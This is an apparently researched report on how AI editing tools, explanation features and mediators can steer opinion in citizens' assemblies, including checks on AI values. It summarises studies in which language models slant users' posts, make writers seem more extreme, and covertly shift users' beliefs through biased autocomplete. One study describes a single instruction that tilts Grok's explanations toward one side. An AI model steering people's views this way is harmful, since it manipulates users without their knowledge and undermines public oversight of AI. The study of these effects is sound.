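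The researchers used five classifiers to score every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), before and after editing. The classifiers compared each text's embedding with the average embeddings of texts known to be for or against the topic. Together they identified the correct side for about 87 percent of the Twitter posts and 90 percent of the arguments. The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one, so a post that goes from 0.30 to 0.38 has a bias of 0.08. The main analysis excluded edits that switched a text's side, since few users would post those.

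Models from all five families shifted texts in a consistent direction on most topics, and the direction was mostly the same across families. Random errors would have averaged out to about zero. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved the Twitter posts, it moved them toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism.

The researchers also had each model write a statement on each topic. More favorable statements tended to go with more favorable edits, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.41. On atheism, the models wrote favorable statements but edited people's posts against it. An organizer who asked a model for its opinions would therefore learn little about how it edits.

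Gemma's edits favored both Clinton and Trump, which is hard to explain as a political leaning. A general preference for upbeat language could produce this result by softening criticism and strengthening praise. Upbeat wording could also have raised the scores if the classifiers treated it as a sign of support. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their method by instructing the models to take various ideological viewpoints, and the scores moved as expected. So the scores do respond to changes in stance, but they may also respond to tone.

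A positive tone would still matter in a deliberation about AI. If a tool made every comment on a proposed chatbot feature a little more favorable, the feature would seem more popular than it was. AI was not one of the 13 topics, so the size of this effect on comments about AI is unknown.

Even a request to correct only the grammar may not prevent changes in meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models revised essays from 2021, before such models were in wide use. Given the same expert feedback, the models changed the essays more than the human writers had, and moved them in a common direction, toward a kind of text that none of the people had written. This happened even when the models were told to make only grammatical edits.

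However, that study also measured meaning with embeddings, which partly reflect style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined more than 880,000 texts and found that models kept the core content when they polished or rewrote them. The models mainly changed the style, and variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21 to 50 percent. Both findings can be true if an edit keeps what a person is talking about but changes how strongly they seem to feel about it, which can matter just as much in a deliberation.

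### How one instruction changed Grok's explanations

A platform can also influence how people read one another's posts. The social network X has an "Explain this post" feature that uses the company's AI model, Grok, to give readers background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, using the instructions X has published for the feature. Grok explained each post five times and made three claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

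Of Grok's claims about the pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. Of its claims about the pro-life posts, most were supportive and 4 percent were opposed. After accounting for repeated explanations of the same post in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one. The plausible range was wide, from 9 to 38 points, because there were only 78 posts.

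The instructions to Grok contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers removed each one in turn to measure its effect. One was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Adding this guideline to the other three raised the difference in support by about 20 points. Without it, the researchers found no statistically significant bias.

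The test covered one topic and used posts from 2016, so it doesn't show that Grok's explanations lean right in general. But it shows that a single line can create a bias even if it doesn't mention the issue. An assembly's organizers might write a similar line with good intentions, such as telling a tool to "challenge assumptions" when it explains members' comments to one another. That would leave the choice of which assumptions to challenge to the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law is unlikely to prevent such biases, since a slanted text need not be illegal or false.

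### Whether authors correct the edits

Deliberators could protect themselves by checking the AI's text before they submit it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this safeguard. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals, rating their agreement with each one, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the person's own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

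Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. About half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better.

However, when 10,017 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved, they thought that people who used AI were more extreme in their political opinions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also rated these people as more optimistic and less angry. The analysis included participants' edits and left out AI paragraphs that participants had liked less than their own. The distortions were smaller, but did not disappear, when the model had the person's full paragraph to work from.

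This evidence is stronger than a comparison of embeddings because it comes from human readers. It also shows a problem separate from directional bias. If AI makes both sides seem more extreme by the same amount, the average opinion stays the same but the group looks more divided, and a consensus tool could miss agreement that exists.

The AI also hid differences in confidence that are useful in a deliberation. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed less confident than 90 percent of the others gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained only 2.6. An undecided member may be the most open to a good argument, but the others can't tell who is undecided if everyone sounds sure.

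AI users also came across as better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. This could help people whom readers would otherwise dismiss because of their grammar. But if a woman complains that a chatbot misunderstands her because her English isn't good, a tool that rewrites her complaint in perfect English removes the best evidence for it.

When researchers asked writers how acceptable various distortions would be, the writers welcomed clearer writing but mostly objected to seeming more extreme. They may not have noticed that the AI's paragraph made them seem more extreme. However, warning another 669 writers about such distortions did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI's text.

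The researchers also tried to reduce the distortion by changing how the model was used. Instructing it to preserve the writer's stance did not help significantly. It worked better to have the model write several versions and use software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one that distorted the stance least. This cut the increase in how extreme the writers' views seemed from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's text in only 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent, probably because the less extreme versions also seemed less clear and confident. A company that trains its writing tool on users' preferences would therefore have little reason to choose the more accurate versions.

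Nothing important depended on these paragraphs, and people might check more carefully if an assembly were going to act on them. But early data from Habermolt, a real platform where AI agents deliberate on users' behalf, are not encouraging. Low and colleagues report that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one, though some of the others were presumably satisfied. When users corrected their agent's profile, the correction did not carry over to opinions the agent had already submitted elsewhere.

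### Whether writing with AI changes beliefs

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment to measure AI's effect on what people write separately from its effect on what they believe. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It used GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. The researchers had secretly configured the assistant to argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad.

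Independent judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. Participants with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The average difference from the control group was about half a standard deviation. The difference was largest among people who wrote quickly, which suggests that some accepted suggestions to save time, but it was still substantial among those who took four to six minutes to write five sentences.

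In a survey afterwards, 35 percent of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the critical assistant's effect was about as large. The assistants therefore changed people's posts more than twice as much as their stated opinions. Part of the difference in the posts probably came from sentences that participants never fully agreed with.

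Only 30 percent of participants whose views the assistant contradicted recognized that its suggestions were unbalanced, and only 10 percent of those who agreed with it did.

An important weakness of the experiment was that the researchers didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since run two more experiments that address this and other doubts. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

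In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing, while others read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help. The first group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the control group. Reading the list had a smaller effect, so new information can't fully explain the change. Something about writing alongside the AI made its arguments more persuasive. Even if organizers give participants a carefully balanced briefing, a writing tool could undo that balance.

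Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the AI's suggestions. Comparing their essays with the suggestions would have found no copied words, so their beliefs could change without any obvious trace of AI in their writing.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants who saw them shifted toward the views expressed in the suggestions, while the control group's views didn't change. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

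Williams-Ceci gives several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or infer what they believe from it. The AI's arguments may also be easier to recall when people answer the survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI shift from searching their memory for ideas to evaluating and developing those the AI presents. The man in the opening example might have remembered his father's stories about the chatbot if he hadn't been busy judging a sentence about comfort.

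These experiments deliberately gave the assistants a fairly strong slant, and they measured opinions soon afterwards. The effect may fade, as the effects of persuasive conversations with chatbots mostly do. An ordinary writing tool with a slight, accidental bias would probably have a smaller effect. But assembly members often vote on the same day they write, so even a short-lived change in opinion could affect the result.

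### Why warnings may fail

The second Williams-Ceci experiment also tested warnings. The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. Together with the failed warnings in the study by Röttger and colleagues, this is fairly strong evidence that a notice on a deliberation platform would not be enough.

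Warnings have worked in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI. Those who knew the AI made mistakes were less likely to adopt its bias. In one experiment, however, they still followed the AI's wrong suggestions while they had them, and the warning helped only when they later worked alone. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot also persuades people less in conversation if they believe it favors the opposing party.

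People may be able to use a warning only if they can tell which ideas came from the AI. A recommended label or a chatbot's argument is easier to separate from their own thinking than a phrase that appears in the middle of their own sentence. This is speculative, but it would explain why the same kind of warning fails in writing and helps elsewhere.

### When rewriting improves the tone

Rewriting had a much better result in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023). In October 2022, the experiment had 1,574 Americans discuss gun laws in online chats, pairing people who wanted stricter laws with people who didn't. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, which regularly interrupted before a message went out and suggested three other ways to phrase it. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their right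 to a different view, and one was more polite. The sender could pick one, edit it or keep the original.

Senders accepted two-thirds of the rephrasings. Their partners rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without AI did, which mostly meant that they felt more respected and understood. Their willingness to respect political opponents in general was also 2.5 points higher, or about 6 points higher if the conversation lasted long enough for all four planned interventions. The senders didn't rate the conversation higher, but their respect for opponents rose by a similar amount.

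Participants' views on gun regulation moved slightly in all the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. The researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no remaining gain in respect.

Several differences could explain why these participants kept their views while those in the co-writing experiments changed theirs. The assistant was meant to change the tone of messages and had no instructions to argue for a side. Many Americans also have firm opinions about guns, and probably fewer do about standardized testing. Timing may also matter, because senders wrote their own message before seeing any alternatives. Mor Naaman, who worked on the co-writing studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea is his. A direct test would give everyone the same assistant but show half of them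 its suggestions only after they had finished a draft.

Rephrased messages can misrepresent people even if their positions haven't changed. Argyle and colleagues sorted the messages by subject, such as background checks or school safety, and found that the rephrasings left the mix of subjects unchanged. But a message can become milder without changing subject, and the accepted rephrasings contained more hedging and more agreement than the originals. If someone wrote "You people don't care about dead kids" but sent "I understand that gun rights matter to you, but I worry about children's safety", the conversation would probably go better, but the other person would underestimate how angry the sender was.

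This may be a good tradeoff in a discussion meant to build mutual respect. It is riskier in a check on AI values, where the assembly needs to know how serious a complaint is. Organizers could use the softened message in the discussion and keep the original for the record.

### How small changes could add up

A small bias in how an AI tool edits comments can enter a discussion repeatedly, because people respond to the edited comments they read, and the tool adds the bias again if it also edits their responses. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this process with a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how people in a network influence one another.

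Each person i has an opinion x_i between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor), and x_i(0) is their starting opinion. Their stubbornness, λ_i, is the weight they always give to that starting opinion. The rest of the weight, 1 − λ_i, goes to what they see other people say. W_ij is the share of this attention that person i gives to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. In every round t, people update their opinions as follows:

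x_i(t + 1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t))

The symbol Σ_j means adding up over all the people j whom person i pays attention to. The function f represents the AI's editing, so if someone's opinion is x, others see f(x). In the simplest version of the model:

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

Here m, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the original opinion keeps, and ν is the neutral point, the position that the AI leaves unchanged and toward which it pulls all others. A smaller m means a stronger pull.

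Suppose m is 0.8, the neutral point is 0.7 and the average opinion in a group is 0.4, so the group leans against a proposal. An opinion of 0.4 appears to others as 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. The one-off bias, which is the average change from a single edit, is 0.06.

To calculate the lasting effect, suppose also that everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3 and that everyone's comments receive the same total attention. Without AI, the average would stay at 0.4. With it, the average eventually shifts by:

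(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias = 0.7 / 0.44 × 0.06 ≈ 0.095

The group ends up at about 0.495, almost evenly balanced, although nobody has heard a new argument. The lasting shift is about 1.6 times the one-off bias because people move toward the edited opinions, and the AI then edits the opinions they have moved to. The drift eventually stops because people's stubbornness pulls them back toward their original opinions.

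The lasting shift depends heavily on stubbornness. If stubbornness were 0.6, the shift would be only about 0.035, less than the one-off bias. If it were 0.1, the shift would be about 0.19, and the group would end up in favor. The lasting shift exceeds the one-off bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in this example means a stubbornness below about 0.44. Groups discussing unfamiliar questions, such as how an AI agent should handle a user's secrets, may well be less stubborn than groups discussing abortion.

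Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks, including part of Twitter with about 80,000 users. They estimated f from Gemma's edits instead of assuming the simple formula. In some simulations, 60 percent of users edited their posts with AI. On abortion, the lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the smaller side. However, the simulated users influenced one another according to the model's rules, so the results show what could happen if those rules are right.

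Some evidence suggests that the simple formula, in which AI pulls opinions together, is wrong in places. Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes people seem more extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues found instead that when people relied heavily on a model to write essays, nearly 70 percent more of the essays stayed neutral on the question. A model may strengthen a view the writer has already stated and fill in a neutral one when the writer hasn't stated any. If so, no single value of m would describe both situations.

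The network model also assumes that AI editing changes only what other people see, and that authors keep their opinions until they read other people's posts. If writing with AI changes the author's mind too, the lasting shift could be larger than the formula predicts.

### Assemblies and online processes

The model poorly describes a citizens' assembly that meets briefly and face to face. It assumes that every opinion passes through the AI, but people at the same table hear one another directly. They can notice hesitation or anger that an edit would have removed, and ask what someone meant. They also hear from experts and change their minds because of evidence and arguments, whereas people in the model only average the opinions around them.

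A short meeting also leaves little time for the bias to build up. In the worked example, the group's average shifts by 0.042 after one round, 0.066 after two and 0.079 after three. An assembly whose members exchanged AI-edited comments once and then voted would therefore shift by less than the one-off bias. The network would need at least two rounds to amplify that bias. However, the assumption of equal attention may fit an assembly quite well, since moderators try to give everyone a similar amount of time.

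Most of the assumptions are more realistic for a large online process that lasts for weeks. Participants know one another only through text, the same tool may edit everyone's contributions, and people can read and reply many times. After ten rounds, the group in the example would have shifted by almost the full 0.095. Comments also receive roughly equal attention if the platform shows them at random. If it promotes popular comments instead, a few authors will have much more influence than the rest, and the simple formula no longer applies.

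If only half the participants used the tool, spread evenly across the group, the lasting shift in the example would still be about 0.057. The model leaves out the fact that people leave and join an online process. Newcomers who bring unedited opinions would slow the drift, but if they start by reading what others have posted, they may move toward the neutral point before they write anything.

Holding a deliberation online need not change its results. In the Finnish trial of Stanford's platform, opinions shifted in similar ways online and in person, and an earlier study also found that the platform could match an in-person deliberation on a comparable topic, according to Gelauff and colleagues. But the platform's automated moderator never rephrases what participants say, so these findings do not show whether AI rewriting changes opinions.

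Many assemblies combine the two settings by collecting public comments online before a small group meets in person. If a tool has edited those comments, the members are exposed to the full one-off bias, which repeated online exchanges may already have increased. Although the members can question one another about their own views, they can't ask thousands of absent commenters what they originally wrote.

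## Whether agreement on an AI-written text shows shared reasoning

An assembly can approve a text by a large majority without settling its disagreement. Suppose the members are discussing what a chatbot should do when a teenager mentions self-harm. Some want it to alert the parents. Others had violent parents themselves and want it to tell nobody. An AI mediator drafts "Chatbots should involve a trusted adult where appropriate", and 90 percent vote for it.

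The groups may have resolved their differences. For example, the first group may have learned that a parent is sometimes the danger, and everyone may have come to think that the teenager should choose the adult. Or they may still disagree, and accept the wording because each side can read its own view into "trusted" and "where appropriate". The text and the vote would be the same in both cases, but a company that adopted the rule would know what to program only in the first.

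Early data from Habermolt, the website where AI agents deliberate for users, suggest that widely acceptable texts do tend to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations and had two models judge the results. The statements that won the site's own election were judged to represent users best, but they scored only 2.2 out of 5 with one judge and 1.5 with the other for how easily a policymaker could act on them, where 2 means a direction without specifics. Statements from a model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how well these specific statements represented users. The first rated them better than a plain AI summary in 26 percent of its clear verdicts, and the second did so in 87 percent, so it is uncertain how much support a clearer text would lose.

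### Meta-consensus

Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, argue that good deliberation should produce meta-consensus, which is agreement about the nature of an issue but not necessarily about what to do. It can concern values, beliefs or choices. The vote on the teenager rule does not show whether members agree in this way. If they did, they would accept that safety and privacy both matter, even if they ranked them differently. They would find it credible that alerts save some teenagers and endanger others, and they would agree on which options deserve consideration.

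Niemeyer and Dryzek add that people's preferences should fit their reasons. Members who see the issue alike should want similar things, and those who want different things should be able to explain how their values or beliefs differ. This standard excludes what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people support the same decision for unrelated reasons. These agreements are common and often work, but Niemeyer and Dryzek consider them fragile because new facts or a new framing can break them.

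Their example is a citizens' jury held in 2000, in which 12 Australians spent four days on the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. At the start, ten had some way of keeping the road open as their first choice. Some saw little point in closing a road that already existed, while others hoped a better road would stop soil from washing onto coral reefs. During the jury, members came to doubt campaigners' claims that the road was ruining the reef and that local people needed it for access. They worried more about the development the road would bring. By the end, seven of the 12 ranked closing the road first. A mediator looking for common ground on the first morning could have written a popular statement in favor of keeping the road.

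### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, developed a way to measure this, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants privately rate their agreement with 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a handful of policy options, called preferences. They do this before and after deliberating. Researchers then calculate, for every pair of participants, how closely their considerations correlate and how closely their preferences do. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the index as:

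DRI = 1 − (2 / n) × Σ |ρ(C_i, C_j) − ρ(P_i, P_j)|

Here C_i and P_i are the considerations and preferences of participant i, ρ is the correlation between two participants' answers, and n is the number of pairs. The symbol Σ means adding up over all the pairs. If one pair's considerations correlate at 0.6 and their preferences at 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the index for that pair is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Other pairs show what the index rewards:

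| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons, different conclusions | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Disagreement on both | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Same conclusion, unrelated reasons | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The pair who disagree about nearly everything score highest because their preferences differ about as much as their reasons do, while the pair who want the same thing for unrelated reasons score lowest. If a group agrees only on the wording of a text, that agreement should therefore lower its index, or at least not raise it.

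Random answers score near 0 on the index. The Daintree jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49, and the score rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. In a Swedish study, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys.

Conformity usually lowers the index, because people adopt the group's conclusions but keep their own reasons. The index would rise if they adopted the group's reasons too. Niemeyer and colleagues doubt that such conformity explains their results, because pairs who still disagreed on both measures also became more consistent. They also think it unlikely that participants simply adopted the experts' framing, which would have to be comprehensive and persuasive to prevail among people with diverse views.

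An AI mediator might meet that condition, because it can show every member the same framing, in clear prose, as a description of what they themselves think. A higher index would then show that the members share a way of reasoning, but not that they worked it out independently of the AI, which a check on AI values requires. The index can still reveal when members agree on a text without sharing the reasoning behind it.

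The choice of survey statements matters for the same reason. If the list omits the danger that some parents pose, two members who disagree about that danger can appear to reason alike. *How Deliberation Happens* used statements drawn from real public debate. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) explores ways to automate this work, but a measure meant to be independent of a model should not rely on that model to decide which reasons to include.

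### Models deliberating among themselves

Flechtner used the index to test how well language models deliberate with one another. The data come from a benchmark called *Can LLMs deliberate?*, in which groups of five models discussed 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had considered. Each model completed the survey before and after two rounds of discussion. The benchmark used 11 combinations of models, three sets of instructions and five repetitions for each topic, for a total of 1,980 runs. A third of these were controls without discussion.

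The models' discussions averaged 2.94 on a 0-to-4 scale for qualities such as justification and respect, close to the 2.98 for participants in a European deliberative poll. But the index rose by only 0.029 for models, even when they had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The size of the gap is uncertain because the plausible ranges overlap, from about 0 to 0.08 for models and from 0.03 to 0.20 for people. Models gained most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, where values were more in dispute.

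The models' opinions were also much more alike than people's. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' survey answers, which was 18.8 for people before deliberation and about 6.5 for models. After deliberation, the average distance fell by 1.2 points for people and rose by 0.3 to 0.4 for models. This contrast is modest, because the models' opinions had little room to converge and the distance between them grew by only about 5 percent.

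Part of the similarity comes from the design. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with identical instructions, set to give their most likely answers. Groups that mixed models from different companies started with a diversity of 9.5, about half the human figure. In a small pilot, Flechtner also gave each model a viewpoint based on real participants' answers. This raised diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. The models came to agree more about considerations but not about preferences, whereas people's preferences had converged more than their considerations. Flechtner concludes that the models adjusted their reasons to fit their conclusions. But that should have raised the index, so it is unclear what the models were doing.

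Discussion between models can still be useful when a question has a correct answer. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that three small models from different companies improved one another's judgment on tasks such as estimating quantities and forecasting events. Flechtner's results suggest that these gains may not carry over to disputes about values.

Flechtner's runs included no people, so they don't show what happens when people deliberate with a model's help. A model might be unable to really disagree with copies of itself and still help five people understand their own disagreements. The study is more useful as a warning about evaluation, because an organizer who graded only the transcripts would have rated the models as highly as human citizens.

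### What the Habermas Machine's result leaves open

Flechtner also applies this reasoning to the Habermas Machine, whose group statements participants preferred to those of human mediators. Participants' rankings show that the machine is good at writing statements people like, but not whether people integrated one another's perspectives or the machine found a framing that everyone could tolerate. Flechtner says the published result is underdetermined, meaning that both explanations fit the evidence, but does not say it is wrong.

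Flechtner also argues that a system built on predicted rankings is suspect because language models struggle to rank policy options coherently. This argument is weaker, since the machine learned from people's real rankings and participants made the final choice themselves.

The best reply is that participants also changed their own positions. Tessler and colleagues (2024) found that groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after simply sharing opinions. If the statement had only been worded to suit everyone, members would have had little reason to change their private positions. Tessler and colleagues (2026) add that the machine looks for common ground, which they define as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. Its designers originally chose to set aside the quality of the reasoning. On this view, Flechtner holds the machine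 to a standard it was not designed to meet.

The reply rebuts the claim that mediation produced nothing but good wording, but people can become less divided without sharing more of their reasoning. Suppose two members' considerations and preferences both correlate at 0.2, which gives a perfect index of 1. After mediation, their preferences correlate at 0.8 and their considerations still at 0.2. They are much less divided, but their index has fallen to −0.2. The published comparison can't distinguish this case from one in which their reasons converged too.

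Members may also have changed their views because they trusted the AI system. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that the results may have been affected by participants seeing the system as objective, and that they could have trusted it because they misunderstood how it works.

An experiment could decide between Flechtner's two explanations by giving participants the index survey before and after deliberation. Researchers would randomly assign some groups to the Habermas Machine, some to reading one another's opinions without a mediator, and some to talking directly. If the machine's groups approved their statements and their index rose as much as it did in the groups that talked, Flechtner's doubt would be much weaker. If approval was high but the index stayed flat or fell, that would mean the agreement was mainly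 in the wording. A group of five contains only ten pairs, so the experiment would need many groups. It would also need questions that people initially see differently, since a group whose index starts near 1 has little room to rise.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change in human deliberations to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. If members of an AI-mediated group changed their minds for the same reason, they should be able to name an argument from another member that persuaded them. If they could only repeat the group statement, their agreement would be weaker evidence of shared reasoning.

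### Delegates and simulated citizens

Researchers can ask human participants for their reasons, but in some proposals AI systems deliberate instead. In one version, an AI delegate represents a particular person. In the other, models play fictional citizens who represent groups of the public.

Habermolt is the main working example of delegation, with 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions by May 2026. An agent keeps a written memory of its user and regularly looks for discussions to join, often without the user's knowledge. Low and colleagues found that opinions based on longer user profiles were no more distinctive and, if anything, slightly more similar to the others. This is weak evidence that the agents didn't use the information in the profiles, because users with long profiles may resemble one another.

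Delegation also makes shared reasoning harder to measure. If the agents answered the index survey, the results would describe the agents. If the users answered it, their scores might not change, because they were absent when the reasons came up. Low and colleagues note that a user might still learn something by reading the winning statement. But if the user then edits an opinion, the edit doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented that opinion or the user had changed their mind.

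Simulated citizens have no user to correct them, so researchers have to compare them with real people. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, did this with data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. They gave models 13 facts about each participant, such as party, age and income, and had them answer the poll's questions before and after reading briefing materials. The clearest failures were on five questions about supporters of the opposing party, answered on a scale from 0 to 10:

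| Who answered | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, while real voters became less hostile. Simulated voters from three other models also became less hostile, but the change was five to seven times too large, and DeepSeek V3's simulated voters barely changed. Depending on which model it relied on, an agency could have concluded that deliberation makes partisans more hostile, makes them much less hostile, or has no effect.

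The comparison is not entirely fair, because the real voters also talked in moderated groups and questioned experts, while the simulated voters mainly got the briefings. When Wali and Tayyab let the simulated voters see one another's responses, GPT-5.1 moved the wrong way on fewer questions, but Gemini overshot by even more. GPT-5.1 also did better on policy questions, moving the wrong way on 12 of 47. Newer models or fuller descriptions of each person might also help.

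In another test, whose result is harder to dismiss, they replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as gardening, chess and the history of pasta. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and by Gemini both became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in real people after a full deliberation. A change of opinion in a simulated citizen is therefore poor evidence that an argument would persuade anyone. Changes in real people seem to be better evidence, since those who talked to chatbots in the study by Hewitt and colleagues tended to change their opinions as deliberators had.

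Flechtner accepts models as tools that help people reason, for example by translating or prompting them to reflect, but not as participants whose contributions count as reasons in their own right. DemocracyNext objects to AI delegates for a different reason, listing them among the uses of AI that weaken people's capacity for self-reflection.

In a check on AI values, simulated citizens could still help organizers find confusing questions or missing objections before a real assembly meets. If the simulated citizens rejected a chatbot's behavior, that would also be worth investigating, because the model would be predicting objections to conduct that its developer had allowed. Their approval would be very weak evidence that the behavior is acceptable, because an error in how the model represents what people care about would affect both the chatbot's behavior and the simulated citizens' judgment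 of it.

Delegates can do somewhat more, because they can pass on what real users told them. If a woman tells her delegate in an interview that a chatbot alerted her violent father, the delegate can report that to a deliberation she doesn't attend. But if the interview covered only tariffs and housing, the delegate has to guess her view when it later joins the deliberation about teenagers without her, and the assembly will hear what a model predicts a woman like her would think.

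## Safeguards against steering in assemblies and deliberative polls

An assembly doesn't have to accept or reject AI as a whole, because its organizers can decide which jobs to give a model. A citizens' assembly has at least eleven that a model could do:

| Stage | Job for the model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Translate | Lost meaning, especially in languages with little training text |
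| Planning | Sort the public's suggestions for the agenda | A problem never reaches the agenda |
| Learning | Simplify and summarize briefings | Slanted framing |
| Learning | Help members form questions for experts | Milder questions |
| Learning | Answer members' own questions | False or one-sided answers that no expert sees |
| Discussion | Facilitate | Extra weight for some proposals |
| Discussion | Rate the quality of discussion | Pressure to talk in the style the model rates highly |
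| Discussion | Play devil's advocate | The model picks the objections |
| Discussion | Combine the results of many groups | Rare views disappear |
| Drafting | Write consensus statements | Wording that hides disagreement or favors a side |
| Follow-up | Explain the result to the public | Different audiences get different accounts |

The risk of steering is greatest when a model influences what members consider and they have nothing to compare its work with. This is most true when the model answers questions on demand, combines the results of many groups or writes consensus statements. A member who asks a chatbot in the evening whether AI companies already test for bias may repeat the answer to the group as fact the next morning. Using a model to explain the result poses less risk to the verdict, since members have already voted.

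Translation is the most common AI feature on participation platforms. People Powered's *Using AI during a participatory process, part 1*, a guide for organizers, found it on 19 of 30 platforms. It is also one of the easier uses to check, because bilingual participants can catch many of its mistakes.

### Choosing the model and its instructions

Finland's 2025 citizens' assembly on energy is a well-documented example of these choices. Researchers from the University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute brought together 53 people, chosen by lot from volunteers, to recommend policies on household energy use to two ministries. The assembly met for six days in January and February, including two on Zoom. *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino et al., 2025), a Finnish-language report on the assembly, describes how the organizers used AI at each stage.

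The organizers considered at least six models and chose ChatGPT 4o because it was cheap and easy to use, and the version they bought met their data protection requirements. Some of the alternatives required a programmer or a supercomputer. These were good reasons in an assembly on energy, but in an assembly on AI values the same choice could result in OpenAI's model summarizing complaints about OpenAI. Using another company's model would remove this conflict of interest, but not the faults that models share.

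A public body that wants to choose AI tools more carefully needs staff who can evaluate them. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that most public bodies lack such staff. Vendors then interpret loose specifications as they like, and institutions often waive their audit rights or use them poorly. There is also no international certification for AI tools in deliberation. Weinberg recommends hiring technical staff and developing a certification standard, which would cost far more than a chatbot subscription.

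The instructions deserve as much attention as the model. On the first day, the Finnish organizers told ChatGPT to find the themes that recurred in members' questions and then write the nine questions that best reflected what members wanted to know. Asking for recurring themes puts a question that only one person asked at a disadvantage, even though the request sounds neutral. Organizers could let members read and amend the instructions before anyone uses them. This would take perhaps half an hour, but members might not foresee how a particular phrase would affect the results.

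### Telling people about the AI

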